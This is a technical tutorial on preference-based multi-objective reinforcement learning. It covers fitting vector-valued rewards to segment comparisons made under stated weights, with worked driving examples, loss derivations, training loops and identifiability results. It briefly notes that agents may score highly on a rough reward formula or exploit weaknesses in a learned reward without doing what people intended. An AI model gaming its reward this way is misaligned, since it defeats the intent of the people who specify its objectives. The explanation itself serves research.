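# Learning a vector-valued reward from preferences stated under a weight vector

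## What does it mean to prefer one segment to another under a weighting?

Preference-based multi-objective reinforcement learning trains an agent that has several goals when nobody can write a formula for how well it does on each one. A teacher sees two short segments of the agent's behaviour and a weight for each goal, then picks the segment that is better under those weights. A learner uses many such choices, made under different weights, to estimate a separate reward for each goal. A user can then choose any weights and get behaviour that matches them. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) sets out the method in this form.

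### States, rewards and weights

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy, π, gives the probability of each action in every state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The usual measure is the discounted return, a sum in which a reward *k* steps ahead counts γ^k as much as one now, for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts a little over a third as much as one now.

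Mu and colleagues use a simulated highway as a test. The state holds the positions and speeds of a car and its neighbours, and the actions are to speed up, slow down, change lane to either side or carry on. The reward has three components: speed, keeping to the right-hand lane and avoiding collisions. An example needs only two of these, speed and safety.

A vector-valued reward has one number per objective, **r**(*s*, *a*) = (*r*₁, *r*₂) for two objectives, so the return of a policy is also a vector. Single-number returns always put two policies in order, but vector returns may not. Suppose three driving policies have expected returns of (30, 10), (10, 20) and (10, 10), where the first number is the return for speed. The third policy is a poor choice because each of the others matches it on one objective and beats it on the other. The returns alone don't determine which of the first two is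 better. A policy is Pareto optimal when no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Among these three, the first two are Pareto optimal. The set of all Pareto optimal policies is called the Pareto front.

Choosing between two segments requires a weight vector **w**, which has one non-negative number per objective, with the numbers summing to one. Linear scalarisation multiplies each component of the reward by its weight and adds the results. For two objectives, this gives **w**·**r** = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂, a single number by which segments can be ranked. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) defines a weight as the amount that one unit of an objective contributes to the total. Weights therefore have meaning only together with the units of the rewards, so the instruction "speed and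 safety count equally" is incomplete until someone defines a unit of safety.

### Why learn rewards from comparisons

All of this assumes that someone has written down the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is unclear what formula over the robot's sensor readings would measure how well the egg is scrambled, and an agent trained on a rough formula may score highly without doing what anyone wanted. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but cannot easily demonstrate how to move a body with many joints and a very nonhuman shape. A person also cannot reward the agent directly throughout training, because it takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

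Even so, people can often recognise good behaviour. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, asked which was better, fitted a reward function to the answers, and used that function in place of the person during training. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average question, and each experiment with human feedback needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour nobody had an obvious formula for. The next section explains how to fit the reward function when the reward is a vector.

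Christiano and colleagues credit the idea to earlier work on much smaller problems, going back to Akrour and others in 2011 and Wilson and others in 2012. Akrour's group asked for comparisons of whole trajectories, meaning complete runs of behaviour. Using short clips instead, the 2017 experiments gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human effort.

Such a clip is a segment, a run of consecutive states and actions σ = ((*s*₁, *a*₁), …, (*s*_H, *a*_H)), usually of fixed length *H*. *PAWS* (2026), a method for learning from segment preferences, uses only short segments of fixed length because people are less reliable at judging long ones. Christiano and colleagues noted early on that the two segments generally begin in different states, which complicates the comparison. The teacher may be comparing a car that starts in heavy traffic with one that starts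 on an empty road.

Fitting a reward is also optional. *SP3O* (2026) uses segment preferences to estimate the difference in return between the two segments, then updates the policy from those estimates without a reward model. The advantage of fitting a vector-valued reward is that the same estimate can be reused for a weighting that nobody had in mind when the teacher was answering.

### What a single reward hides

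The early methods fitted one number per step. Designers who write rewards by hand usually do the same, combining bonuses and penalties and adjusting the amounts until the behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that the designer tries only a handful of the possible weightings, so the accepted one may be far from the best. They also point out that doubling the reward for power output need not double the power, and that the engineer ends up deciding how much flood risk a region should accept for its electricity, which they think someone else should decide.

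In their example, a household robot has smashed a vase, and someone asks why it did not swerve. An agent with a single reward can report only that swerving had a value lower by 3.451. An agent with separate objectives could answer that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then object that the robot misjudged the risk to the dog, or that it judged the risk correctly but gave it too much weight. These faults have different remedies, and the owner could not tell them apart from the single number.

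If the right weights are known and will never change, a single reward is enough. Hayes and colleagues grant that a known utility function reduces the problem to an ordinary one with a single objective. Learning a vector is therefore worthwhile when the weights are unknown, disputed or likely to change. Driving seems to be such a case. Mu and colleagues point out that an operator could raise the weight on safety in bad weather and get more careful driving from the same policy without retraining it.

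### One question and its answer

Each record in the method's data has four parts: a first segment, a second segment, a weight vector that the teacher receives with the question, and a label for the answer. The weight vector distinguishes these records from those of 2017. It is a stated weight because the learner stores it with the answer.

This example works through one question, using invented numbers and three-step segments. In segment A, the car drives fast and fairly close to the vehicle in front, and its rewards for speed and safety are (1, 0.5), (1, 0) and (1, 0.5). In segment B, the car stays farther back, and the rewards are (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). The rewards sum to a return of (3, 1) for A and (1, 2) for B. The return difference, **D**, is A's return minus B's, calculated separately for each objective.

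| | Speed | Safety | Score at weights (0.5, 0.5) | Score at weights (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Segment B | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| **D** = A − B | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

With equal weights, the teacher prefers A, which scores 2 to B's 1.5. When safety has four-fifths of the weight, the teacher prefers B, which scores 1.8 to A's 1.4. The same teacher has given opposite answers about the same two segments, and neither answer is an error. The preference switches when speed has a weight of one third, where both segments score 5/3 and the teacher should have no preference.

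(These are plain sums. Mu and colleagues discount within the segment as well, which at their setting of γ = 0.99 would shift each return here by less than two per cent.)

The preference between A and B can change with the weights because they are a conflicting pair, meaning each is better on one objective. If B were worse on both, A would be preferred at every weighting. The preference also depends on the units. Measuring safety on a scale twice as fine would make the returns (3, 2) and (1, 4), and the two segments would then tie at 2.5 under equal weights.

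If we discard the weights and keep only the answers, A has won once and lost once. A single reward can then do no better than score the two segments equally, which is wrong at both weightings. Whether that is a loss depends on why the answers disagree. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) fitted one scalar reward to the answers of a hundred simulated annotators who contradicted one another. These annotators all shared the same hidden reward, but differed in how randomly they chose, how short-sighted they were, how often they made mistakes, and how readily they called a tie. Averaging out such disagreement is sensible. Mu and colleagues consider a different kind, in which some people like brisk driving and others cautious driving, and propose to treat it as a difference in weights. Averaging would then erase the differences in preference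 that one wanted to learn. Real annotators presumably disagree for both reasons, and a recorded weight helps only to the extent that the teacher judged by it.

The literature has no common convention for the label. Here it is 1 when the teacher prefers the first segment, 0 when the teacher prefers the second, and 0.5 for no preference. In the example, it is 1 at weights (0.5, 0.5) and 0 at (0.2, 0.8). Mu and colleagues use both directions. In their notation table and their definition of a preference, 0 means that the first segment is better, but a later formula gives 1 for the same case. So does their scripted teacher, a program that answers from a hidden true reward in place of a person. This looks like a slip of notation, but a programmer who combined their definition with their scripted teacher would learn every reward with its sign reversed. In *LEMUR*, a successor to the method, Adikari,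 Peng and colleagues (2026) write their loss so that 1 marks the second segment as preferred.

"No preference" can also mean more than one thing. People in the 2017 experiments could call two clips equally good or say that they were unable to compare them, and Christiano and colleagues kept the ties and dropped the pairs people could not compare. Mu and colleagues give 0.5 to both ties and unclear judgements. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, think that dropping incomparable pairs wastes information, because an expert who cannot choose between a fast clip and a safe one has shown where the objectives conflict. They therefore make "incomparable" a fourth label. Under a stated weight this difficulty should not arise, because the weighted sum makes any two segments comparable, although a teacher may still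 be unsure of the sums.

### Three problems that look alike

Drago and colleagues warn that in multi-objective work "preference" often means the weights themselves, so "learning preferences" may mean searching for **w** or something else entirely. Below, "preference" always means a teacher's answer about two segments, and we call **w** the "weights".

If the teacher judges without error, a label of 1 means that **w**·**D** > 0. The problems differ in which parts of this inequality the learner is given.

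In the problem Mu and colleagues study, the learner is given **w** and has to infer the rewards behind **D**. An answer of "A" at equal weights means that *D*₁ + *D*₂ is above zero, and answers at other weights narrow the possibilities further. Adikari and colleagues study the same kind of problem with several teachers. The learner is given each teacher's own weight profile, and every label is a judgement under one specific weighting close to that profile. Methods that ask about one objective at a time also, in effect, collect preferences under known weights. For example, "Which clip is safer?" asks for a preference under the weights (0, 1).

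If instead the rewards are known and the user's weights are not, the learner can compute **D** = (2, −1) and infer from an answer of "A" that this user puts more than a third of the weight on speed. Drago and colleagues call this the dual problem. They include in it the work of Zintgraf and others (2018), who ask users to compare outcome vectors, and of Shao and others (2023), who ask about policies and sets of trajectories. This approach suits a water authority that can already measure flood risk and power output and needs to find out how its public would trade one against the other. It doesn't help with the scrambled egg, where the rewards are unknown.

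Sometimes the learner knows neither the weights nor the return difference. According to Drago and colleagues, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) assume an expert who weighs the objectives privately and reports only which trajectory is better. The inequality then contains the product of two unknowns, so very different pairs can fit the same answer. A return difference of (2, −1) judged at weights (0.8, 0.2) gives a margin of 1.4 for A, and so does a difference of (−1, 2) judged at (0.2, 0.8). The expert may have chosen A because it is faster and they favor speed, or because it is safer and they favor safety. A later section discusses what the learner would need to distinguish these cases.

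Drago and colleagues drop the assumption that the expert has settled on a weighting. Their expert clearly prefers a segment only when it is better on all objectives, and labels the pair "incomparable" when the objectives conflict strongly enough. This demands less of the expert than comparing segments under stated weights, but the labels don't record how much speed would make up for how much safety, as stated weights would.

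## How is a vector-valued reward fitted to the answers?

Fitting a vector-valued reward adds one operation to the 2017 method, a weighted sum. A neural network estimates the rewards, and a formula turns the estimates into a probability that the teacher prefers the first segment. The learner then adjusts the network until these probabilities agree with the recorded answers.

### From estimated rewards to a probability

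The network takes a state and an action and returns *m* numbers, one per objective. We write this estimate as **r̂**(*s*, *a*). Adikari and colleagues use a network with three hidden layers of 256 units and call it "weight-conditioned", which is a little misleading, because the weights are not an input and are used only later, in the score. A network that took the weights as an input could return unrelated rewards for each weighting. Answers of the form "A" or "B" can separate the objectives here only because the same *m* numbers have to fit the answers at every weighting.

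The learner adds up the estimates over a segment σ of length *H*, objective by objective:

**R̂**(σ) = Σ γ^t **r̂**(*s*_t, *a*_t), with *t* running from 0 to *H* − 1.

Mu and colleagues use this version, in which the first step counts most. Christiano and colleagues and LEMUR leave out the discount, which assumes that the teacher does not care when in the clip something happens. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) discounts in the opposite direction for one of its scripted teachers, on the grounds that a person may remember the end of a clip best. The choice hardly matters for Mu and colleagues, because their segments have at most ten steps and the last step still counts at least 0.91 times as much as the first. With the same discount, the last step of a fifty-step LEMUR segment would count 0.61 times as much as the first.

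The segment's score is the weighted sum **w**·**R̂**(σ). Every operation after the network is linear, so the difference between the scores of A and B is **w**·**D̂**, where **D̂** = **R̂**(A) − **R̂**(B) is the estimated return difference. The Bradley-Terry model turns this difference into a probability:

*P*(A preferred | **w**) = exp(**w**·**R̂**(A)) / [exp(**w**·**R̂**(A)) + exp(**w**·**R̂**(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−**w**·**D̂**)).

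The log-odds of an answer "A" equal **w**·**D̂**. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the network has found the true rewards of the running example, so that **D̂** = (2, −1), again with plain sums. At equal weights, the log-odds are 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the probability of "A" is 0.62. At weights (0.2, 0.8), the log-odds are 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the probability of "A" is 0.40. Under this model, the teacher is more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one in both cases, but still gives the wrong one about 40% of the time.

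These probabilities depend on the size of the rewards. If we doubled all the rewards, the two probabilities would move to 0.73 and 0.31. In the *B-Pref* benchmark, Lee and colleagues control this scale explicitly by multiplying their scripted teachers' scores by a constant. When the constant is zero, the teacher chooses either segment with equal probability, and as the constant grows without limit, the teacher always picks the segment with the higher return.

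Mu and colleagues use a scripted teacher of this last kind. It always picks A at equal weights, however narrow the margin, so the Bradley-Terry model does not accurately describe it. The fit can still get the direction of every preference right, but the answers put no limit on how large the learned rewards can grow.

### Comparing the probability with the label

The learner measures the error on each record with the cross-entropy. With *P* for the predicted probability of "A" and *y* for the label (1 for A, 0 for B), the loss is

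*L* = −*y* log *P* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *P*),

and the learner minimises its average over all records. When the answer is "A" only the first term remains, and it is small when *P* is close to 1. Mu and colleagues write the label inside the loss as two shares, one for each segment. The same notation appears in Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, an influential method with a single reward. It is the safer form to program from, because each share belongs to a named segment and nobody has to remember what 0 means. The likelihood and the loss are otherwise standard: *PrefMoE* (2026), a recent method for learning a single reward from noisy answers, uses both, with the same three label values.

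| | Weights (0.5, 0.5) | Weights (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of "A" | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Probability of "A" | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Label | 1 | 0 |
| Loss | 0.47 | 0.51 |

With two numbers per step, the losses on these two records add up to 0.99. A single reward cannot bring the total below 1.39, because at best it scores the two segments equally.

Multiplying every reward by ten leaves all the preferences unchanged but lowers the total loss from 0.99 to 0.025, because the model now assigns a probability near 1 to two answers that it already had right. Something other than the likelihood therefore has to limit the size of the rewards. Christiano and colleagues penalise large network parameters, and tune the penalty so that the loss on held-out answers stays between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the answers used for fitting. Mu and colleagues list no such penalty in their settings, so stopping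 after a limited number of steps presumably keeps their rewards bounded.

A confident prediction also produces a large loss when a person clicks the wrong answer by accident. If the model gives log-odds of 6 for A and the teacher accidentally clicks on B, the loss on that record is 6. Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is a random click, reasoning that people make some errors at a constant rate, even on pairs where the better segment is obvious. This assumption replaces *P* with 0.9*P* + 0.05 and halves the loss in the example to about 3. Neither Mu and colleagues nor Adikari and colleagues include this allowance in their likelihood. It may be worth restoring for human teachers, since the methods tested in *B-Pref*, which fitted the formula without it, often did poorly once a scripted teacher gave the wrong answer one time in ten.

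### What "no preference" does to the fit

A tie is labelled 0.5, which gives the loss terms for the two answers a weight of one half each. Their sum is smallest when *P* = 0.5, so a tie pushes the fit toward **w**·**D̂** = 0. A tie can be more informative than a choice because it gives an equation, while an answer of "A" gives only an inequality. If the teacher calls the two driving segments equal at weights (1/3, 2/3), the learner can infer that the gain in speed is exactly twice the drop in safety. From an answer of "A" at those weights, it could infer only that the gain is more than twice the drop.

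Some evidence suggests that ties help in practice. Lee and colleagues let a *B-Pref* teacher answer "equal" whenever two segments' returns differed by less than a threshold. On a hard task with a four-legged walker, agents learned better from this teacher than from one that always chose the segment with the higher return, possibly because a forced choice between near-equal segments gets the same label as a choice between a good segment and a terrible one. These tests used a single reward, and nobody seems to have repeated them under stated weights.

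The scripted teacher of Mu and colleagues gives 0.5 only when the two weighted returns are exactly equal. Such ties almost never occur when rewards are on a continuous scale, such as speed. They must be common in the resource-gathering task, where the agent receives a reward only when it brings home gold or a gem or is killed, because two segments in which nothing happens tie at every weighting. Christiano and colleagues met the same situation in Atari games and found that ties were still informative as long as they were not too common.

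An answer of 0.5 can distort the fit if it also stands for "I can't tell". Suppose a person looks at the running pair under equal weights, cannot work out the trade-off, and gives 0.5. The loss treats this nearly uninformative answer as precise evidence of a tie, so it favours estimates with *D̂*₁ + *D̂*₂ = 0, although the true sum is 1. Skipping such a question would be better than recording 0.5.

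Drago and colleagues avoid the confusion by giving "incomparable" its own probability. Their model uses no stated weights. It gives each of the four possible answers a score, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The score for "A" is half the sum of the return differences, and the score for "B" is its negative. "Indifferent" has a constant score, and the score for "incomparable" grows with the spread among the objectives. For differences of (2, −1), with a constant of 0.5 for indifference, a sensitivity to conflict of 1 and no further bias towards "incomparable", the model gives "incomparable" a probability of 0.68 and "A" a probability of 0.13.

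The four answers are harder to fit than preferences stated under a weight vector. With stated weights, the loss is convex in **D̂**, meaning that it is bowl-shaped and has no separate dips in which a search could get stuck. (It is not convex in the network's parameters, but that is true of nearly all neural network training.) Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model of the four answers that behaves sensibly at the extremes can have a convex loss for every answer. Roughly, this is because "incomparable" is a likely answer when A is much faster and much less safe than B, and equally likely when the roles are reversed. Halfway between these cases, the segments are equal on both objectives, and the likely answer is "indifferent". The loss for an answer of "incomparable" is therefore low in both cases and high halfway between them, which is impossible for a convex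 function.

Drago and colleagues describe feedback under stated weights as a reduction to a single-objective problem. This is right about the form of the loss. The reduction is an advantage, but it requires the teacher to weigh the objectives.

### What one answer changes

To improve the estimate, the learner computes how the loss changes when **D̂** changes a little. Write *z* for the log-odds **w**·**D̂**. The derivative of −log *P* with respect to *z* is −(1 − *P*), and that of −log(1 − *P*) is *P*. Weighted by the label, they give

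∂*L*/∂*z* = −*y*(1 − *P*) + (1 − *y*)*P* = *P* − *y*.

Since *z* changes by *w*ᵢ for every unit of *D̂*ᵢ, the gradient with respect to the whole vector is

∂*L*/∂**D̂** = (*P* − *y*) **w**.

The first factor is the prediction error, and the second is the weight vector that the teacher received. An answer therefore changes each objective's estimate in proportion to that objective's weight in the question. If safety had a weight of zero, the answer does not change the safety estimate. In the fruit-tree task of Mu and colleagues, which has six objectives, uniformly drawn weights average one sixth per objective, so a typical answer has a small effect on any one of them.

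Weights are never negative, so a single answer moves the estimates for every objective in the same direction. An answer of "A" raises the estimate of A's advantage in both speed and safety, even when A is the less safe segment. Only a combination of answers under different weights can correct this error.

We can follow the correction in the running example. Let the learner begin with **D̂** = (0, 0), which predicts 0.5 for every question.

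- The label "A" at weights (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.5 − 1) × (0.5, 0.5) = (−0.25, −0.25).
- The label "B" at weights (0.2, 0.8) gives (0.5 − 0) × (0.2, 0.8) = (0.1, 0.4).

The sum is (−0.15, 0.15). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a step of size one takes the estimate to (0.15, −0.15). Both signs are right, because A is faster and less safe. The first answer alone would have raised both numbers. The second lowered the safety number more than the speed number because safety had four times the weight of speed.

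The new estimate still predicts a tie at equal weights, so the sizes of its two numbers are not right yet. A second step of the same size leads to about (0.30, −0.28), which favours A at equal weights and B at (0.2, 0.8), as the teacher did. Further steps keep increasing the magnitudes of both numbers, and many other estimates would fit these two answers just as well. The next section covers how much a larger set of answers narrows the range of possible estimates.

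In practice the learner adjusts the network's parameters, not **D̂** directly. Each step of segment A receives the gradient (*P* − *y*)**w**, discounted by its position, and each step of B receives the opposite. A single record therefore can't identify which step of A was unsafe. In the example, the car drives too close only in the second of A's three steps, but the fit lowers the safety estimate for all three. The network can attribute the low safety to close following only because the same parameters must also fit other segments, which contain similar moments with and without it.

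### The training loop

Mu and colleagues' method, Pb-MORL, alternates between asking for preferences and training, instead of collecting all its answers first, fitting the reward once and then training a policy. They argue that a good reward model might need a large number of answers in advance, and that a model fitted to too few will match those few closely and be wrong elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues also argued that fresh answers during training keep the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

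1. The agent acts in its environment, at random for an initial period and then by its current policy under some weight vector. The learner stores every transition in a replay buffer, together with the estimated reward vector and the weights. (A transition is one state, the action taken there and the state that followed.)
2. Every 500 iterations, the learner draws 300 pairs of segments from the buffer, and ten weight vectors. The teacher judges every pair under every vector.
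3. The learner adds these 3,000 records to the earlier ones and refits the reward network by gradient steps on random batches.
4. It runs the new network over the whole replay buffer and overwrites the old reward estimates.
5. Policy training continues on the stored transitions. A later section describes the algorithm for this step.

The preference between the two driving segments switches where speed has a weight of one third, so if weights are drawn uniformly, six or seven of ten answers about this pair would be "A" and the rest "B". A single answer shows only which side of the switch its weights lie on, but the ten together show which two neighbouring weights the switch lies between. This gives a rough measure of how the difference in speed compares with the difference in safety.

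The plan suits a scripted teacher better than a person. At the three to five seconds per question that contractors needed in 2017, one round of 3,000 answers would take a person two and a half to just over four hours, and the loop has many rounds. Judging by a stated weighting probably takes longer. By comparison, each teacher in LEMUR's experiments on a simulated running robot answers 3,900 questions in total.

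Adikari and colleagues also ask for preferences in rounds and argue, like Christiano and colleagues, that a reward model fitted only once becomes inaccurate as the policy moves away from the behaviour it was fitted to. Yet LEMUR draws all its segment pairs from a buffer of exploratory behaviour recorded before policy training begins, so its later rounds add answers about that behaviour but none about what the trained policies do. Pb-MORL follows the argument more closely because it draws its pairs from the current replay buffer, which Mu and colleagues manage so as to keep the reward model accurate near the current policy's behaviour.

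### Why the stored rewards have to change

Step 4, known as relabelling, updates the reward estimate attached to each transition in the replay buffer. The name is misleading because the teacher's labels don't change. A comparison made early in training is still valid later.

Suppose an early network assigned close following a safety reward of 0.6, and after more answers the estimate is 0.1. Without relabelling, the buffer holds old transitions marked 0.6 and new ones marked 0.1 for the same manoeuvre. The policy learner estimates an action's value from the stored reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, so it would learn a mixture of the two figures that changes with the age of the data. The car would keep following too closely because of the outdated 0.6 rewards.

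Christiano and colleagues dealt with changing rewards by choosing policy-learning methods that use only fresh experience and then discard it, but such methods need far more interaction with the environment. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel reused old experience to reduce the interaction needed. Because the stored rewards become outdated when the reward model changes, they recomputed all of them after each update. This requires one pass of the network over the buffer and no further answers from the teacher. Pb-MORL and LEMUR both adopted this method, with vectors in place of single numbers.

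The benefit of relabelling is less clear than the argument for it. When Adikari and colleagues switched it off on the running robot, returns fell only modestly. Returns fell much more when they gave each policy its own replay buffer instead of a shared one. These tests used one environment and scripted teachers, and the effect of relabelling presumably depends on how much the reward model changes between rounds.

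### One reward model per teacher

Pb-MORL has a single reward network, on the assumption that one consistent teacher gave all the answers. LEMUR has one network for each teacher. These networks share no parameters, and each learns only from its teacher's answers.

The set-up has two kinds of weight. Teacher *j* has a profile **ω**_j, a weight vector over the objectives that describes what this teacher wants, such as 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for safety. A second weight vector, **v**, has one number per teacher, which sets how much that teacher counts when the agent has to serve them all.

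The profile enters in the reward model. Teacher *j*'s network returns a full vector **R̂**_j(*s*, *a*) with one number per objective, and the learner fits it with the likelihood given above, without a discount, at the weights recorded with each answer, which lie close to the profile. The learner then projects the vector onto the profile:

*r̂*_j(*s*, *a*) = **ω**_j·**R̂**_j(*s*, *a*).

This leaves one number per teacher. These numbers form the reward vector that the policy learner receives, and the weights **v** combine them. Each component of this vector is therefore one teacher's satisfaction, whereas in Pb-MORL the components are speed and safety.

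Suppose a brisk teacher has profile (0.8, 0.2), a cautious teacher has profile (0.2, 0.8), and both networks have recovered the true return difference of (2, −1). A is better by 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 for the brisk teacher and worse by 0.4 for the cautious one. If the two teachers count equally, A wins by 0.5 × 1.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. A single teacher who weighs speed and safety equally would give the same margin, because the average of the two profiles is (0.5, 0.5).

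The agent can therefore only make trade-offs that lie between the profiles. Setting **v** to (1, 0) produces the car that the brisk teacher wants, which still puts a weight of 0.2 on safety. For the running robot, Adikari and colleagues use profiles of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) over speed and control effort. If both networks recover the same rewards, the policies cover only speed weights from 0.4 to 0.6, whereas a user of Pb-MORL can ask for any weighting from 0 to 1. LEMUR, however, is built to find compromises among particular people, and the narrower range may not be a drawback for that purpose.

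Each reward model in LEMUR could output a single number instead of a vector, because only the projection reaches the policy. Adikari and colleagues tested this by giving each teacher three single-output networks, averaging their outputs, and fitting them without the profile. The agent still learned policies that served both teachers, though the vector version did somewhat better and varied less between runs. They suspect that answers given under slightly different weights make the fit more stable, but they don't claim to have shown this.

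It is less clear whether the teachers need separate networks. In Adikari and colleagues' formal set-up, all the teachers judge by the same hidden reward vector, and the learner stores each answer with its weights. Two teachers can then give different answers without contradicting each other, just as "A" at (0.5, 0.5) and "B" at (0.2, 0.8) were consistent in the running example. One shared network could fit all the answers, and it would learn from every teacher instead of just one. Adikari and colleagues argue that a model fitted to the pooled answers of conflicting teachers has to average over contradictions, but in this set-up that is true only of a model that ignores the weights.

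Separate networks make more sense when the teachers disagree about the objectives themselves. Two people may both put half the weight on safety but disagree about whether a two-second gap is safe. No choice of weights reconciles their answers, and a shared reward would encode a notion of safety that neither holds. Adikari and colleagues motivate their method with robot operators, who are closer to this case because non-experts can judge whether the robot placed an object correctly but only experts can judge the stability of its grip.

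## What do the answers determine when the weights are stated?

Many values of **D** still fit after two answers. More answers rule out most of them, and unlimited answers would leave either one value or a family of values that further answers cannot distinguish. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited answers determine it, except for changes we can specify. If the teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model, a pair's return difference is identifiable once the questions use as many linearly independent weight vectors as there are objectives.

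This result follows from the formula for *P* by school algebra. The theorems of Mu and colleagues are about policies. One of them assumes a reward model that agrees with all the teacher's preferences, and shows that training on it finds the best policy for each weighting. It does not establish how many different rewards would agree equally well.

### One equation for each weighting

Suppose the teacher judges segments A and B many times at equal weights and prefers A in 62.2% of cases. The log-odds are then log(0.622/0.378), which is 0.5. At weights (0.2, 0.8) the teacher prefers A in 40.1% of cases, so the log-odds are −0.4. Under the model the log-odds equal **w**·**D**, which gives two equations:

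0.5*D*₁ + 0.5*D*₂ = 0.5

0.2*D*₁ + 0.8*D*₂ = −0.4

Doubling the first equation gives *D*₁ + *D*₂ = 1, and multiplying the second by five gives *D*₁ + 4*D*₂ = −2. Subtracting the first result from the second gives 3*D*₂ = −3, so *D*₂ = −1 and *D*₁ = 2, which is the true return difference.

The general proof uses the same calculation. With *m* objectives, take *m* weight vectors as the rows of a matrix *W* and put the matching log-odds in a column **z**. Then *W***D** = **z**. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, *W* has an inverse and **D** = *W*⁻¹**z** is the only solution.

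If the questions use fewer than *m* independent weight vectors, some non-zero vector **n** satisfies **w**·**n** = 0 for all of them. The differences **D** and **D** + **n** then give the same log-odds on every question, so no number of answers can distinguish them. For example, if every question uses equal weights, the single equation *D*₁ + *D*₂ = 1 fits both (2, −1), where A is faster and less safe, and (0, 1), where A is equally fast and safer. Adikari and colleagues say they vary the weights because, with *d* objectives, questions at a single weighting would leave the other *d* − 1 directions unconstrained.

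The reward itself is even less constrained in that case. The learner could add any function of state and action to the speed reward and subtract the same function from the safety reward without changing any prediction at equal weights. This would not affect a policy trained for equal weights, but a policy trained for any other weighting could be arbitrarily bad.

With two objectives, any two different weight vectors are linearly independent, because the entries of each sum to one. With three objectives, the possible weight vectors form a triangle, and three of them are linearly independent unless they lie on one line.

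In LEMUR the weights vary only a little. For a teacher with profile (0.6, 0.4), the random weight on speed has a standard deviation of about 0.09 at the spread that Adikari and colleagues use. They say that this identifies the components "only locally", near the profile. They are right when the number of answers is limited, because small errors in the log-odds become large errors in **D** when the weights are close together. For an exactly linear teacher and unlimited answers, their claim is too weak, because two nearby weightings determine **D** as surely as two distant ones.

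The weightings can be spread across different pairs. Mu and colleagues ask about every pair at ten weightings, but LEMUR draws a new pair and a new weighting for each question. Both can work, because the same reward function has to fit the answers about all the pairs. Suppose the reward for each of *m* objectives is linear in *k* known features of the behaviour, such as speed and distance to the vehicle ahead. There are then *mk* unknown coefficients, and each question gives one linear equation in them. With two objectives and ten features, twenty suitably varied log-odds are enough to find the coefficients.

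Without stated weights, the learner needs more questions, and the answers determine less about the reward. Drago and colleagues let the teacher answer "incomparable". Their method needs at least *k*(*k* + 1)/2 distinct feature differences, or 55 for ten features, and then recovers the sum of the objectives exactly. With two objectives, the answers do not determine which objective is which, or how large the differences between them are. With three or more, infinitely many rotations of the reward fit equally well, because the probabilities in their model depend only on the sum and spread of the return differences. For example, differences of (1, 0, −1) and about (1.15, −0.58, −0.58) have the same sum and spread, so the model gives them the same probabilities. A question at weights (0, 1, 0) would distinguish them, because the log-odds would be 0 for the first and −0.58 for the second.

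### What stays open

Knowing **D** for every pair is not quite the same as knowing the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward leave various kinds of data unchanged. They prove that if a Bradley-Terry teacher compares segments of every possible length, the answers determine the reward of every transition that can occur. As they point out, this result depends on comparisons that few experiments would include, such as one between a single transition and an empty segment.

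Their result is for a single reward, but it extends to a vector reward when the weights are stated, because at each weighting the teacher judges by the single reward **w**·**r**. We can apply the result at *m* independent weightings and then solve for the components as above.

When all segments have the same length, the answers leave at least an additive constant undetermined in each objective's reward. Adding 0.3 to the safety reward of every step raises the safety return of both segments by the same amount, so **D** does not change. The constant is harmless if episodes never end or always last equally long, because every policy gains the same amount. If the agent's behaviour affects the length of an episode, the constant acts as a bonus or a penalty for staying in the task. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) makes this point about single rewards and reports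 that, unless the learner deals with the constant, this way of fitting rewards can perform catastrophically badly with both human and simulated answers.

The constant can matter a great deal in one of the benchmark tasks of Mu and colleagues. An agent steers a submarine towards treasures that are worth more the farther away they are, and it loses one point on the time objective at every step. Every full segment has seven steps and so loses seven points, which makes the whole time objective a constant that the answers do not determine. If the learner set it to zero, the submarine could always head for the most distant treasure, however heavily the user weighted time. The answers give information about the time penalty only if some segments include the end of an episode and the learner counts the steps after it as zero. Mu and colleagues report nearly the same average performance here as with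 the true rewards, so some of their segments presumably include the end of an episode.

With several objectives, the effect of the constants also depends on the weights. Suppose the learned speed reward is too high by 0.2 per step and the learned safety reward is too low by 0.2. The error favours long episodes when speed has more than half the weight and short episodes when safety does. If a crash ends the episode, a user who puts more weight on safety could get a car that crashes sooner.

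One remedy is to include pairs that carry information about the constant. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), adding such pairs led to near-optimal behaviour more often, for every dataset and every amount of data tested. Those experiments used a single reward. Under stated weights, the extra pairs would also need *m* independent weightings, because there are *m* constants to determine.

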